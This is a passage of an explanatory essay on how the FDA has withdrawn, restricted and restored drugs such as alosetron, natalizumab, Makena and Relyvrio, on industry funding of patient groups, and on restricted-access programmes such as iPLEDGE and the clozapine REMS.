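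FDA later ended the REMS altogether, in 2023 according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*. FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* gives the reasons. Reports of injury had not risen after the 2016 changes, and an analysis of insurance and medical records from 2016 to 2020 found colitis at about the rate already stated on the label. Surveyed doctors still understood the risks, even though fewer were taking the training. Use was falling, and patients now had other approved drugs.

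The FDA relaxed part of the programme, watched for several years and then removed the rest, which was a sensible way to lift a restriction. The drug is no safer than it was in 2000, and the label still carries the FDA's strongest warning.

### Natalizumab had a stronger case

In multiple sclerosis (MS), the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord, which can leave people unable to walk. Natalizumab, a monthly infusion, keeps immune cells from entering the brain. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in November 2004. In the main trial (Polman et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2006), it cut relapses by 68% over the first year and the risk of a lasting increase in disability by 42% over two years. For many patients, no other drug then on sale worked as well.

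Biogen Idec and Elan, the makers of natalizumab, suspended sales on 28 February 2005 after two trial patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML). In PML, the common and usually harmless JC virus destroys brain tissue. PML often kills, and many survivors are severely disabled. The companies soon found a third case, in a patient who had taken the drug for Crohn's disease. Two of the three patients died.

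While sales were suspended, researchers examined 3,116 people who had already taken the drug. The examinations included brain scans and tests for the virus. Yousry and colleagues (2006), also in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported no further confirmed cases and estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months' treatment, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. The drug still carried a risk, but patients and doctors could now weigh an estimate of that risk against a large and well-measured benefit.

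Patients campaigned for natalizumab as well, and many spoke at an FDA hearing in March 2006. The advisory committee voted unanimously to bring it back, and the FDA agreed on 5 June. *How patients' voices can change drug approval* (Patient Focused Medicines Development, 2018) attributes the drug's return to the patients' efforts.

The conditions for natalizumab were much stricter than alosetron's. Every US doctor, pharmacy and infusion centre that handled the drug had to register, as did every patient. A nurse went through a checklist for signs of infection before each infusion, and doctors had to report on each patient at three months, six months and every six months after that. Staff at registered centres gave the drug by drip, so patients could not easily get it outside the system. The FDA also told doctors not to combine natalizumab with other drugs that affect the immune system, since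 both MS patients who developed PML had been taking it with interferon.

PML then appeared in patients taking natalizumab alone. *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* (Bloomgren et al., 2012) reports 212 confirmed cases among 99,571 patients worldwide by the end of February 2012, or 2.1 per 1,000. That is twice the 2006 estimate, mainly because the risk grows with length of treatment and few people had taken the drug for more than two years before the suspension.

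By then doctors could tell which patients were in most danger. A blood test that the FDA cleared in January 2012 detects antibodies to the JC virus. Someone without antibodies has probably never caught the virus. Bloomgren and colleagues combined the test result with how long a patient had taken natalizumab and whether they had ever taken drugs that suppress the immune system.

| Patient group | PML cases per 1,000 patients, months 1–24 of treatment | Months 25–48 |
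|---|---|---|
| Antibodies, earlier immunosuppressants | 1.6 | 11.1 |
| Antibodies, no earlier immunosuppressants | 0.56 | 4.6 |
| No antibodies | 0.09 or less over the whole period | |

The highest-risk group faced more than 100 times the risk of the lowest-risk group. The lowest figure is an estimate because all 54 patients whose blood had been stored before they developed PML had antibodies. People can catch the virus during treatment, so doctors repeat the test. Still, a patient without antibodies could now continue with little fear of PML, and one with antibodies could plan to switch drugs before the third year.

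If the makers had kept natalizumab off the market for good, researchers would have had far fewer patients to learn this from. But the patients who took it between 2006 and 2012 accepted a larger risk than anyone had told them about, and some died as a result. The case for bringing back a poorly understood drug to study it depends on the drug having a benefit as large as natalizumab's and on someone counting the injuries.

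### Tegaserod waited twelve years

Tegaserod speeds movement through the bowel, and the FDA approved it in 2002 for women with IBS and constipation. Sixty-one other countries also approved it, according to *The Zelnorm epidemiologic study (ZEST)*. Its average benefit over placebo was modest, like alosetron's.

The first safety concern about tegaserod was abdominal surgery. In trials, nine of 2,965 patients on the drug had abdominal operations, compared with three of 1,740 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence about the heart was more serious. When the manufacturer, Novartis, pooled 29 trials, 13 of 11,614 patients on tegaserod (about 1.1 per 1,000) had suffered a heart attack, stroke or severe angina, compared with one of 7,031 on placebo (about 0.14 per 1,000). *Systematic review*, a study of the heart safety of drugs of this type, notes that such rare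 events are unlikely to show up in trials done before approval.

Novartis stopped selling tegaserod, a constipation drug, on 30 March 2007 at the FDA's request. In July the agency let doctors apply for it on behalf of women under 55 who had no satisfactory alternative and no known heart problems. That scheme ended in April 2008. Patients could then get the drug only in an emergency that threatened their lives or required a hospital stay, which constipation rarely causes.

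IFFGD objected that regulators were holding bowel drugs to a stricter standard than other medicines. It pointed to common over-the-counter painkillers that raise the risk of heart attack. This was a fair complaint about consistency, but it did not get tegaserod back.

Tegaserod returned in 2019 under a different company. By then, outside heart specialists had re-examined the trial records and confirmed fewer of the cardiovascular events, and studies of patients in ordinary care had found no increase in heart attacks or strokes. The trial patients who had these events also tended to have existing heart disease or risk factors for it. The FDA therefore approved the drug only for women under 65, and the label ruled out anyone who had already had a heart attack, stroke or angina.

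Tegaserod (Zelnorm) left the US market again in June 2022, three years after its return. Alfasigma, the company selling it, said that withdrawing it was a business decision unrelated to safety. By then patients had newer constipation drugs to choose from, and few had gone back to tegaserod.

### How much did the campaigns contribute?

The campaign probably mattered most for alosetron, which had the weakest evidence. By 2002, little had been learned since 2000 about how to prevent the injuries. The main changes were that the company would now accept restrictions it had rejected and that thousands of patients had told the FDA how ill they were. Their accounts gave the agency a good reason to take severe IBS more seriously and accept more risk in treating it, but they didn't help it predict who would get colitis.

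Natalizumab would probably have returned without a campaign, though perhaps later or for fewer people. It had a large proven benefit against a serious disease, and a safety review had covered more than 3,000 patients. With tegaserod, patients' complaints seem to have achieved little by themselves. The FDA changed its mind only after the evidence about heart attacks changed.

In all three cases the FDA allowed the drug back for a smaller group than before, or on stricter terms. None of the campaigns restored the old arrangement, in which any doctor could prescribe the drug to almost anyone with the illness. The FDA's consent was also not enough to keep a drug available, because a company had to find it worth selling to so few patients. Glaxo withdrew alosetron when the FDA would have let it stay on the market, and Alfasigma stopped selling tegaserod when the FDA had no objection to it.

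## When did regulators resist patients' campaigns, and who paid for them?

The FDA has also refused patients who campaigned just as hard. In November 2011 it revoked its approval of bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer, despite pleas from women who believed the drug was keeping them alive.

Bevacizumab blocks a signal that tumours use to grow blood vessels. The FDA gave it accelerated approval for breast cancer in February 2008 (Karst, 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*). The agency relied on a trial in which the drug had delayed tumour growth by about five and a half months. The delay was only about one to three months in two later trials, and women on bevacizumab did not clearly live longer in any of the three. Some suffered severe bleeding, heart attacks or a perforated bowel.

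Genentech, the drug's maker, contested the withdrawal at a two-day hearing in June 2011, where patients described years of good health on the drug. R&D World reported that the FDA's outside advisers voted 6–0 for withdrawal, after an earlier panel had voted 12–1 for it.

Those women may have been right that Avastin was helping them, and the FDA could have kept the approval for a smaller group, as it had with alosetron. The commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, chose full withdrawal because Genentech had not identified any group whose benefits outweighed the risks, according to Pink Sheet's *Avastin Loses Its Breast Cancer Claim*. The company then planned a trial to test whether a biological marker could identify such patients (AFP's *US revokes Roche's Avastin for breast cancer* (2011)). The trial found that the marker did not predict who would benefit.

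Hamburg's decision left bevacizumab on sale for some colon, lung, kidney and brain cancers. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, though insurers may refuse to pay, so a woman with breast cancer could still get it if her doctor agreed and someone paid. European regulators looked at much the same trials and kept the breast cancer approval for use with one particular chemotherapy drug, so the evidence could support more than one decision.

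### How a formal hearing works

The best record of the procedure comes from the hearing on Makena, a weekly hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. Witten (2023), who ran the hearing, described the procedure step by step in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*.

To withdraw a drug's approval, the FDA's drug centre first tells the maker what it proposes and why. The maker has 15 days to ask for a hearing and another 30 to submit its evidence. From then on, the drug centre is one side of a dispute that the commissioner's office decides. Witten came from a different part of the agency. Janet Woodcock, who had run the drug centre during the alosetron dispute and was now acting commissioner, stood aside because she had already been involved in the Makena case.

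Both sides file their arguments in advance, and the FDA publishes the questions its advisers will answer. The Makena panel had 15 voting members. Ten panel members were practising obstetricians, and others included a statistician, a consumer representative and a patient representative. Witten had asked the company and the drug centre what kinds of expertise the panel needed.

The hearing took place online over three days in October 2022. Each side presented its case and took questions from the other side, the panel and Witten. Twenty members of the public, including patients and doctors, also spoke, and anyone could send written comments for another two weeks. The panel then voted on three questions, and members explained their votes in public.

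| Question | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the later trial confirm a benefit to babies? | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Does the evidence show that Makena reduces the risk of premature birth? | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Should it stay on the market during another trial? | 1 | 14 | 0 |

These votes were advisory. Witten wrote a report with her own recommendation in January 2023, both sides had until March to respond, and the commissioner and chief scientist issued a written decision explaining their reasons in April. In the bevacizumab case, the decision was 69 pages long (RAPS).

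A campaigner who loses in this way can at least see what the agency considered and where it disagreed. The main drawback is delay. In October 2020 the drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena, but the company kept selling it for two and a half years. A law passed in December 2022 streamlined the process, too late for Makena. The hearing is also less independent than a court, since everyone who decides works for the same agency as the officials who want the drug withdrawn.

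### Makena's failed trial and the request for more time

The FDA gave Makena accelerated approval in 2011, based on a trial in which 36% of the women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The placebo group started at higher risk, so this difference may overstate the drug's benefit. In that group, 41% had already had at least two premature births, compared with 28% of the women on Makena, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The FDA says a drug for preventing preterm births does not work* (2022).

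The second trial was almost four times as large, with 1,708 women. Of those on Makena, 23.1% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 21.9% of those on placebo. About 5% of newborns in each group died or had serious complications (Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*).

Covis Pharma, which owned Makena by then, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States. It asked to keep the drug on sale for a high-risk group while it ran another trial. But the company had found the apparent benefit in a subgroup of 87 women by searching the data afterwards and using a new measure. Covis called the analysis "hypothesis generating". If researchers search enough subgroups of a failed trial, they will usually find one in which the drug seems to work.

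The company also argued that women would be more willing to join a new trial if Makena stayed on the market. The patient representative on the panel replied that if she could get the drug elsewhere, she would do that rather than risk getting a placebo.

Several panel members pointed out that no one had proved Makena useless, and one abstained for that reason. But the FDA's rules put the burden of proof on the drug's maker. The statistician Susan Ellenberg defended that rule by saying that "nobody needs a drug that doesn't work."

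In March 2023 Covis gave in and offered to withdraw Makena, but asked for up to 21 weeks, the length of a full course, so that women already having the injections could finish them and the company could use up its stock. The FDA refused and ended the approval immediately. The commissioner and chief scientist said that if Makena's benefits did not outweigh its risks, continued approval was "unwarranted and inappropriate" even for a few months. The FDA's drug centre had also wanted a formal order because it would remove the generic copies at the same time, while Covis had promised only to withdraw "at some point in the future" (Pink Sheet's *Makena*).

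After the refusal, a woman halfway through her course could perhaps still finish it. The FDA did not collect the doses that pharmacies and clinics already had, and it acknowledged that some doctors might keep using them, according to Covis.

I expect a wind-down to help patients when stopping suddenly is dangerous, or when they need time to arrange another treatment. Neither applied here, because no evidence suggested that a woman gained anything from finishing the injections, and there was no other approved drug to move to. Daniel Aaron, a legal scholar quoted by Craven, thought the proposal was "likely just an extension of sales".

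### Who paid for the Makena campaign?

In 2021 a coalition called the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance asked the FDA to keep Makena available and to hold a public hearing. It argued that the second trial had included too few Black American women, who have a higher risk of premature birth. Covis made the same argument.

Covis had also paid to set up the alliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A drug for pregnant women doesn't work, according to the FDA* (2022). The alliance left this out of its letter to the FDA, and staff at the White House and in a congresswoman's office who met its members said they had not known about the funding. The alliance did acknowledge Covis's "initial support" in a leaflet (Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance, 2021). The National Consumers League, which formed the alliance, said that it had a strict "fire wall" and that no donor influenced its position.

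Doctors' organisations received more money than the patients' coalition is known to have had. In 2018, Makena's previous owner, AMAG, gave at least $200,000 to the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and at least $100,000 to the foundation of a society of specialists in high-risk pregnancy. Both bodies kept recommending Makena for some patients after the second trial failed, and both denied that the payments influenced them. At a 2019 FDA meeting, an AMAG executive introduced an expert as "independent" although the company had recently paid him more than $14,000. Earlier that day, she had told the committee that AMAG had paid its invited experts for their time and travel.

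None of this shows that the alliance was wrong about race, and its complaint about who takes part in trials was reasonable. The FDA answered it with data, which is a much better reply than pointing out who paid for the alliance. In the first trial, Makena had worked no better for Black women than for others, and in the second, the agency found no benefit in any group it examined.

### How common is industry funding?

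Covis's support for the alliance was unusual mainly because it was so direct. In a 2017 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, McCoy and colleagues looked at 104 of the largest American patient organisations and found that at least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. At least 39% had a current or former industry executive on the board.

Smaller groups depend on industry somewhat less. Rose and colleagues surveyed a random sample of American patient groups for *JAMA Internal Medicine* the same year. About two-thirds of those that answered had received industry money, but only about 12% of the funded groups got more than half their income that way. Around 8% of respondents said they had felt pressure to fit their positions to a donor's interests. The true share is probably higher, because few people like to admit this, and a charity's director who knows which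 donors pay the salaries can feel pressure without being told anything.

There is less evidence on whether the money changes what groups say. Fabbri and colleagues reviewed the research for the *BMJ* in 2020 and found only four studies that compared funding with positions on disputed issues. The funded groups generally sided with their sponsors. These studies cannot rule out that companies choose groups that already agree with them, though even then the funding helps those groups spread their views. The same review found that only 27% of funded organisations disclosed the money on their websites.

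The bevacizumab hearing fits this pattern. Breast Cancer Action and the National Women's Health Network, which both refuse money from drug companies, supported withdrawing the approval. They also spoke for patients, so a report on patients' views that covered only the women asking to keep the drug would have been incomplete.

### Does funding discredit what patients say?

Sponsorship is a good reason to doubt that a patient group chose its position independently, or that the patients it brings to a hearing are typical. But critics often treat the discovery of a sponsor as settling the argument, even though a woman's loss of a premature baby is just as real if a sponsor paid for her hotel.

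AMAG paid travel costs for some of the mothers who told the FDA's committee in 2019 that Makena had lengthened their pregnancies. They may all have been sincere. In the second trial, 77% of women on Makena carried their babies to at least 37 weeks, compared with 78% on placebo. Even if the drug did nothing, about 770 of every thousand women who took it would have reached 37 weeks, and a company could have found grateful mothers among them. The testimony to the committee was therefore a poor guide to whether Makena works, regardless of who paid the mothers' fares.

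Mothers' individual stories don't show whether Makena worked, and this includes the stories against it. Brittany Horsey, for example, told the Los Angeles Times that she gave birth early twice while taking the drug, then refused it in a later pregnancy and reached 38 weeks.

Patients can still tell a regulator things that a trial does not measure, such as how bad the illness is, which symptoms matter most and how much risk they would accept for relief. Daniel Gillen, a statistician on the 2019 committee, said the mothers had helped him understand how devastating a premature birth can be. But he wanted the randomised trial to determine whether Makena prevented premature births.

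The main harm of sponsorship is that it skews who testifies. A company will pay for satisfied patients to travel, but nobody pays for those who were injured, lost interest or died. The alosetron hearing had this imbalance, and online campaigns have it even without a sponsor. Regulators can partly correct it by seeking out former users and covering their costs too. They would know less if they threw out sponsored testimony, especially about people too ill or too poor to travel without help.

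### What AIDS activists won

The strongest precedent among patients' campaigns comes from the late 1980s, when AIDS killed almost everyone who developed it. In 1987 the FDA approved AZT, the first drug for the disease, after a trial in which 19 patients on placebo and one on AZT died. Many patients could not tolerate AZT and had nothing else to try.

On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. The protest group ACT UP and its allies wanted quicker approvals and access to promising drugs while trials were still running. They got much of what they wanted. From 1989 people who could not join the trials of a second drug, ddI, could get it through an arrangement called the parallel track. Activists joined the committees that planned government AIDS trials. In 1992 the FDA adopted the accelerated approval rules, which it later used for bevacizumab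 and Makena.

Like the activists, drug companies and opponents of regulation wanted faster approvals, and the FDA had begun loosening its rules on experimental drugs in 1987. But AIDS patients had an exceptionally good case, because most of them would be dead within the few years it would take to get better evidence. Many had also learned the science well enough to criticise the design of trials, and they asked for faster research as well as faster access. They also did not look like spokesmen for the industry, since ACT UP had protested inside the New York Stock Exchange against the price of AZT.

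Even so, some activists came to see a drawback to early access. The Concorde trial, published in 1994, tested AZT in 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms. Those who took it straight away had higher counts of an important immune cell, which had looked like a good sign, but they were no more likely to be alive three years later than those who waited. That year the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, infuriated other activists by urging the FDA not to approve another drug, saquinavir, before a larger trial.

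Patients' desperation is a good argument for taking a chance on a drug before it has been properly tested, but a much weaker one for keeping a drug after it has failed in trials. AIDS activists wanted drugs that nobody had yet tested properly, while the patients who defended bevacizumab and Makena wanted to keep drugs that had already done badly in large trials.

### Relyvrio and the promise to withdraw

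Patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) were in a position much like that of AIDS patients in 1988. ALS gradually paralyses people and usually kills them within a few years. In 2020 a trial with 137 patients suggested that the drug Relyvrio slowed the disease.

The FDA's advisers voted 6–4 against approving Amylyx's ALS drug in March 2022. ALS groups lobbied hard, and when the committee met again in September, it voted 7–2 in favour. Amylyx had also brought further analyses, and one of its founders, Justin Klee, had promised to withdraw the drug if a larger trial failed. Connecticut Public's *Lots of drug companies talk about putting patients first* (2024) suggests that this promise may have helped persuade the FDA, though it had no legal force.

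In this case a patients' group, the ALS Association, had funded the company. It had used donations from the Ice Bucket Challenge to give Amylyx $750,000 for research and another $1.4 million towards the trial, and it could recover up to 150% of its investment. The association disclosed this and said it would spend any proceeds on more research. It still had a financial interest in a drug it was asking the FDA to approve, but that interest was far too small to explain why thousands of dying people wanted the drug.

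The larger trial failed in March 2024. On 4 April Amylyx closed Relyvrio to new patients and offered it free to existing patients who wanted to continue after talking to their doctors (Amylyx (2024)). A few thousand people were taking it in late 2023. Amylyx stopped marketing the drug in the United States at the end of October 2024, and the FDA withdrew the approval at the company's request in August 2025 (FDA's *Amylyx Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of New Drug Application for RELYVRIO* (2025)). In Canada the company set a deadline of 31 December 2024.

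Amylyx's phase-out of Relyvrio was much better than the one Covis wanted, even though neither drug had been shown to work. Amylyx stopped new prescriptions at once, admitted why, and gave up the income from a drug that had brought in $380 million the year before. Relyvrio had no serious safety problem, so a frightened patient who kept taking it for a few more months probably came to little harm.

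The ALS Association still defends the early approval. It argues that if Relyvrio had worked, patients would have lost time they didn't have by waiting two years, and that since it didn't work, they had only taken a harmless drug. I find the first argument convincing, but the second leaves out the price of about $158,000 a year, which patients and insurers paid for a drug that didn't work.

The arrangement also depended on Amylyx choosing to keep its promise. Holly Fernandez Lynch, an ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania who had doubted the promise, praised Amylyx for keeping it but found it "concerning" that the company didn't have to. Keeping the promise was expensive. Amylyx's share price fell by more than 80% when the trial failed, and the company cut about 70% of its staff.

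### Elevidys stopped and restarted within days

Duchenne muscular dystrophy destroys the muscles of boys, who usually lose the ability to walk around age 12 and die young. Elevidys is a one-time gene therapy that uses a harmless virus to carry a shortened version of the missing gene into muscle. Its benefit is doubtful, because treated boys in its main trial did only slightly better on a movement test than boys on placebo, and the difference could have been chance. In 2024 a senior FDA official, Peter Marks, overruled the agency's reviewers to make the treatment available to most patients aged four and over.

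In 2025 two teenagers with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, a gene therapy. Neither could walk, and Sarepta, the maker, stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who couldn't walk. In July the company disclosed that a 51-year-old man with a different muscle disease had also died of liver failure after a similar gene therapy.

On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, and the company refused, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025), a group run by patients' families. Three days later Sarepta agreed to a pause. On 28 July the FDA said the company could resume supplying boys who could still walk, having concluded that the drug did not cause the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil.

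The FDA had some medical reason for the distinction. Both Duchenne patients who died were unable to walk, and the Brazilian case had been the main reason to worry about younger, fitter boys. But the speed of the reversal surprised financial analysts. BioPharma Dive noted that anonymous officials had suggested only the week before that Sarepta would first need new safety data. The FDA also credited the "important voice" of the Duchenne community.

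Families had asked for clarity more than for defiance. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy urged both sides to explain themselves and asked the FDA to consider the group's research on how much risk families would accept. Such surveys are better evidence than a few speeches because they can include people who would never testify. The group also had an interest in the therapy, having given $2.2 million towards early research on it in 2017.

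Politics was also involved, though it is hard to say how much. Vinay Prasad, the FDA official responsible for gene therapies and a critic of Elevidys, resigned the day after shipments resumed. Laura Loomer, an activist close to President Trump, had been attacking him online, and Politico reported that Trump had ordered his removal. Prasad returned to his job within two weeks. The White House was evidently taking an interest in him, but that doesn't prove it told the FDA to lift the pause.

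In November 2025 the FDA limited Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk, added its strongest type of warning, for liver failure, and required Sarepta to study about 200 more patients. The families had therefore kept access only for the boys who could walk. By July 2026 sales were falling and Sarepta had hired a new chief executive (Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

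Unlike withdrawing a daily medicine, pausing this treatment takes nothing away from boys who have already had the infusion. But a long pause could permanently exclude boys who are still waiting, because any who stopped walking would no longer qualify.

### Do patients have a right to the drug?

Abigail Burroughs, a student with head and neck cancer, died in 2001 at 21 after failing to get two experimental drugs. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the FDA. The group argued that the US Constitution protects the right of dying patients with no approved treatment left to buy drugs that have passed the first stage of human testing. That stage mainly checks for obvious dangers in a small number of people and provides little evidence of whether a drug works.

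In 2006 a federal appeals panel sided with the alliance by two votes to one, but the full court reversed the ruling in August 2007 by eight to two. American courts recognise an unwritten constitutional right only if it is deeply rooted in the country's history, and the majority found no tradition of access to unproven drugs. The alliance had compared its claim to self-defence, which lets people take otherwise forbidden steps to save their own lives. The majority replied that self-defence had never covered treatments whose safety and benefit were unknown. The dissenters thought the right to try to save one's own life was far older than the FDA and that the government needed a strong reason to interfere with it.

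The majority left it to Congress and the FDA to decide whether wider access would be wise. The ruling concerned drugs that the FDA had never approved. Someone who wanted a withdrawn drug would probably have an even harder case, since the government would already have evidence against the drug.

Campaigners got some of what they wanted from Congress instead. The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets people with life-threatening illnesses seek certain experimental drugs without the FDA's permission, but it does not require any company to supply them.

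## Do restricted-access programmes make hazardous drugs safer?

The FDA let alosetron and natalizumab return only under restricted-access programmes, which are a compromise between selling a hazardous drug to anyone with a prescription and withdrawing it entirely. Some of the medical checks in such programmes save lives, but there is much less evidence that the enrolment and paperwork do.

### How a REMS works

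In a REMS, the manufacturer designs a safety programme, gets the FDA's approval, runs the programme and reports the results to the FDA. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an article explaining the FDA's view to physicians, says that 36 of the roughly 75 programmes in late 2014 only provided information, through letters, websites and fact sheets. The others also restricted supply. HHS OIG's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), an audit by the US health department's inspector general, lists six restrictions the FDA can choose from.

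| Restriction | Hazard it addresses |
|---|---|
| Doctors must have special training or certification | The doctor doesn't know the danger or can't manage it |
| Pharmacies must have certification | Someone outside the programme gets the drug |
| Only certain places, such as hospitals, may supply it | A sudden reaction happens where nobody can treat it |
| Proof of safe conditions, such as a test result, before supply | The next dose would be unsafe for this patient |
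| Regular monitoring | An injury develops unnoticed |
| A patient registry | Nobody counts rare or slow injuries |

By law, each restriction must match a specific serious risk on the drug's label. It must not unduly burden patients, and the FDA must consider those who are very ill or have trouble getting care.

Clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy white blood cells, had one of the most elaborate programmes. On paper, a psychiatrist first read the safety guide, passed a test and enrolled. She then explained the risk to her patient, ordered a first blood test, enrolled him and kept sending his results to a central database. Before each supply, a certified pharmacist checked the database, and had to refuse if the doctor or patient wasn't enrolled, or if a result was missing or too low and the doctor hadn't authorised an exception.

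It is hard to remove parts of a REMS because they depend on each other. FDA officials explained in 2024 that they could not keep only the doctors' training for clozapine, because a doctor who skipped it could go on prescribing unless pharmacies also enrolled and checked that the training had been done.

### Pregnancy tests for thalidomide and isotretinoin

Thalidomide had caused thousands of severe birth defects around 1960, but in 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy. It later became an important treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Doctors, pharmacies and patients all had to register. A woman who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take pregnancy tests before starting, weekly for the first month and at least every four weeks after that. Pharmacies could supply only 28 days' worth at a time.

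Uhl and colleagues reported in *Drug Safety* in 2006 that more than 100,000 patients had registered and only a handful of pregnancies had occurred. In South America, where doctors used thalidomide for leprosy under looser controls, Castilla and colleagues described 34 affected children born after 1965 (*Teratology*, 1996).

The American record is impressive, but it is probably due in large part to who took the drug. Most patients were men, or women past childbearing age, because myeloma mainly affects older people. They were also seriously ill, and had a famous warning to remind them of the danger.

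Isotretinoin is a harder test, because it treats severe acne and many of its users are young women. It causes birth defects in perhaps 20% to 35% of babies exposed to it in the womb. From 2002, a doctor put a yellow sticker on each prescription to certify that the patient had a negative pregnancy test, and the pharmacist had to trust the sticker. In March 2006, a programme called iPLEDGE replaced the sticker with a database, which the pharmacist had to check each month to confirm that the patient had a recent negative test.

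The database made little difference in the best comparison available. Shin and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Academy of Dermatology* in 2011 that patients of one large health system had 3.11 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment before iPLEDGE and 2.67 after it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

National figures look better. Tkachenko and colleagues (*JAMA Dermatology*, 2019) counted 768 isotretinoin pregnancies reported to the FDA in 2006 and between 218 and 310 a year from 2011. But iPLEDGE probably increased reporting at first, and the later fall could also reflect better contraception or fewer prescriptions. When the FDA reviewed the programme in 2011, it had no reliable figures for use of the drug before the restrictions, according to HHS OIG.

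A monthly pregnancy test can stop a woman who is already pregnant from collecting more isotretinoin, but a woman who tests negative can still conceive the following week, while she has capsules left. Preventing that depends on contraception, which the pharmacist can't check.

On 13 December 2021 iPLEDGE moved to a new website and replaced its male and female categories with a simpler question about whether the patient could become pregnant, a change many dermatologists had wanted for the sake of transgender patients. Doctors, pharmacists and patients were locked out, and callers waited hours for help. Patients missed treatment even though their health hadn't changed. Those who could become pregnant had only seven days after a test to collect their capsules, so a few days of technical trouble could force them to take another test. Anyone who missed the first window had to wait 19 days, a rule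 the FDA told manufacturers in 2023 to drop.

### The clozapine blood test

Clozapine helps many people whose schizophrenia has not improved on other drugs. In the trial behind its US approval, 30% of such patients responded to clozapine, compared with 4% on an older drug. A second trial compared clozapine with a newer drug, olanzapine, in patients at high risk of suicide. Over two years, 24% of those on clozapine made a significant suicide attempt or went into hospital because of imminent risk, compared with 32% of those on olanzapine.

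The programme covered clozapine's best-known danger, severe neutropenia, the loss of almost all neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection. In 1975, six months after clozapine was introduced in Finland, 17 patients developed it and eight died (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, 2026). Several countries withdrew the drug. The FDA approved it in 1989 on condition that patients had regular blood tests, a rule pharmacists summed up as "no blood, no drug". From 2005, patients were tested weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and then monthly for as long as treatment lasted.

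The case for testing is strong. According to FDA (2024), doctors worldwide had reported 112 cases of severe neutropenia on clozapine by the end of 1986, before most countries required testing, and 40 of those patients (36%) had died. By August 1997, under weekly testing, there had been 585 cases and 18 deaths (3%). If 1.3% of patients on clozapine develop severe neutropenia, the estimate on the 1989 label, and 36% of them die, the drug kills about one patient in 200. If 0.8% develop it, the rate found in a later US study, and 3% of them die, the drug kills about one in 4,000.

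Testing didn't cause all of that improvement. It picks up cases in which the patient would have recovered anyway, and hospitals have become better at treating infections. But unlike a pregnancy test, a neutrophil count gives early warning, because it falls before the patient gets ill and the doctor can stop the drug in time.

### Why the FDA stopped enforcing the clozapine rules

By 2015 manufacturers were running six clozapine registries. The FDA had them merge these into one REMS, but the new system soon had trouble with its website and transferred records, and the agency suspended enforcement within weeks of the launch. The FDA never enforced the requirement that pharmacists have an up-to-date blood result in the database before dispensing clozapine. In 2016 the manufacturers estimated that enforcing it would prevent 52% of patients from getting the drug (Farchione, 2024, in *Risk Evaluation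 and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products*).

The FDA began enforcing the certification of doctors and pharmacies in February 2019. In November 2021 the manufacturers switched to a new administrator, and everyone had to certify or enrol again. Callers waited a long time for help and some patients could not get the drug, so the FDA suspended enforcement again. From then on, patients could get clozapine without meeting any of the programme's requirements, though about two-thirds to three-quarters still took part.

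These interruptions were themselves dangerous. The psychiatrist Robert Cotes said in Psychiatric News' *APA Files FOIA Request With FDA Seeking Resolution to Clozapine REMS Problems* that even a few missed doses could lead to worse symptoms or a hospital stay. After a patient misses a few doses, the doctor also has to build the dose back up, slowly enough to avoid side effects but fast enough to prevent a relapse.

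The suspension happened to let the FDA see what doctors did when access to the drug didn't depend on testing. They still tested, but less often than the label advised. One study of insurance records found a median of about two tests a month in the first six months of treatment, instead of the recommended four. In another, roughly a fifth of treatment periods had no recorded test during those months.

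Strict enforcement may have done some good. In the second set of records, the share of patients with no recorded test in the first six months was 16% under the old registries and 22% in 2020 and 2021. The pandemic could explain part of the rise. The records must also have missed many tests, since the old rule should have kept patients from getting clozapine without one.

Patients did best where testing was routine. The Veterans Affairs health system, which treats US military veterans, started 6,488 people on clozapine between 1999 and 2023. About 70% had at least 21 tests in the first six months. Only 0.4% developed severe neutropenia within a year, and it caused or may have caused two deaths over the whole period. Veterans Affairs runs its own clinics, laboratories and pharmacies, so its doctors can see results without sending them to an outside database.

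In November 2024 outside advisers voted 14–1 that the FDA no longer needed to make doctors record test results and pharmacists verify them, and 14–1 against compulsory education. One of them, Sascha Dublin, criticised the programme's "punitive and technocratic approach" (Psychiatric News, 2024). The member who voted to keep the records wanted a streamlined version for the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest (FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee*, 2024). That was a sensible compromise, because it would have kept the check during the period when it was most likely to catch a problem.

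The FDA stopped expecting anyone to use the programme on 24 February 2025 and formally ended it on 13 June. FDA (2025) said that the risk remained and that doctors should keep testing on the same schedule, but that the label was now enough to keep the benefits greater than the risks. Doctors knew far more about neutropenia than they had in 1989, and the programme could hinder treatment.

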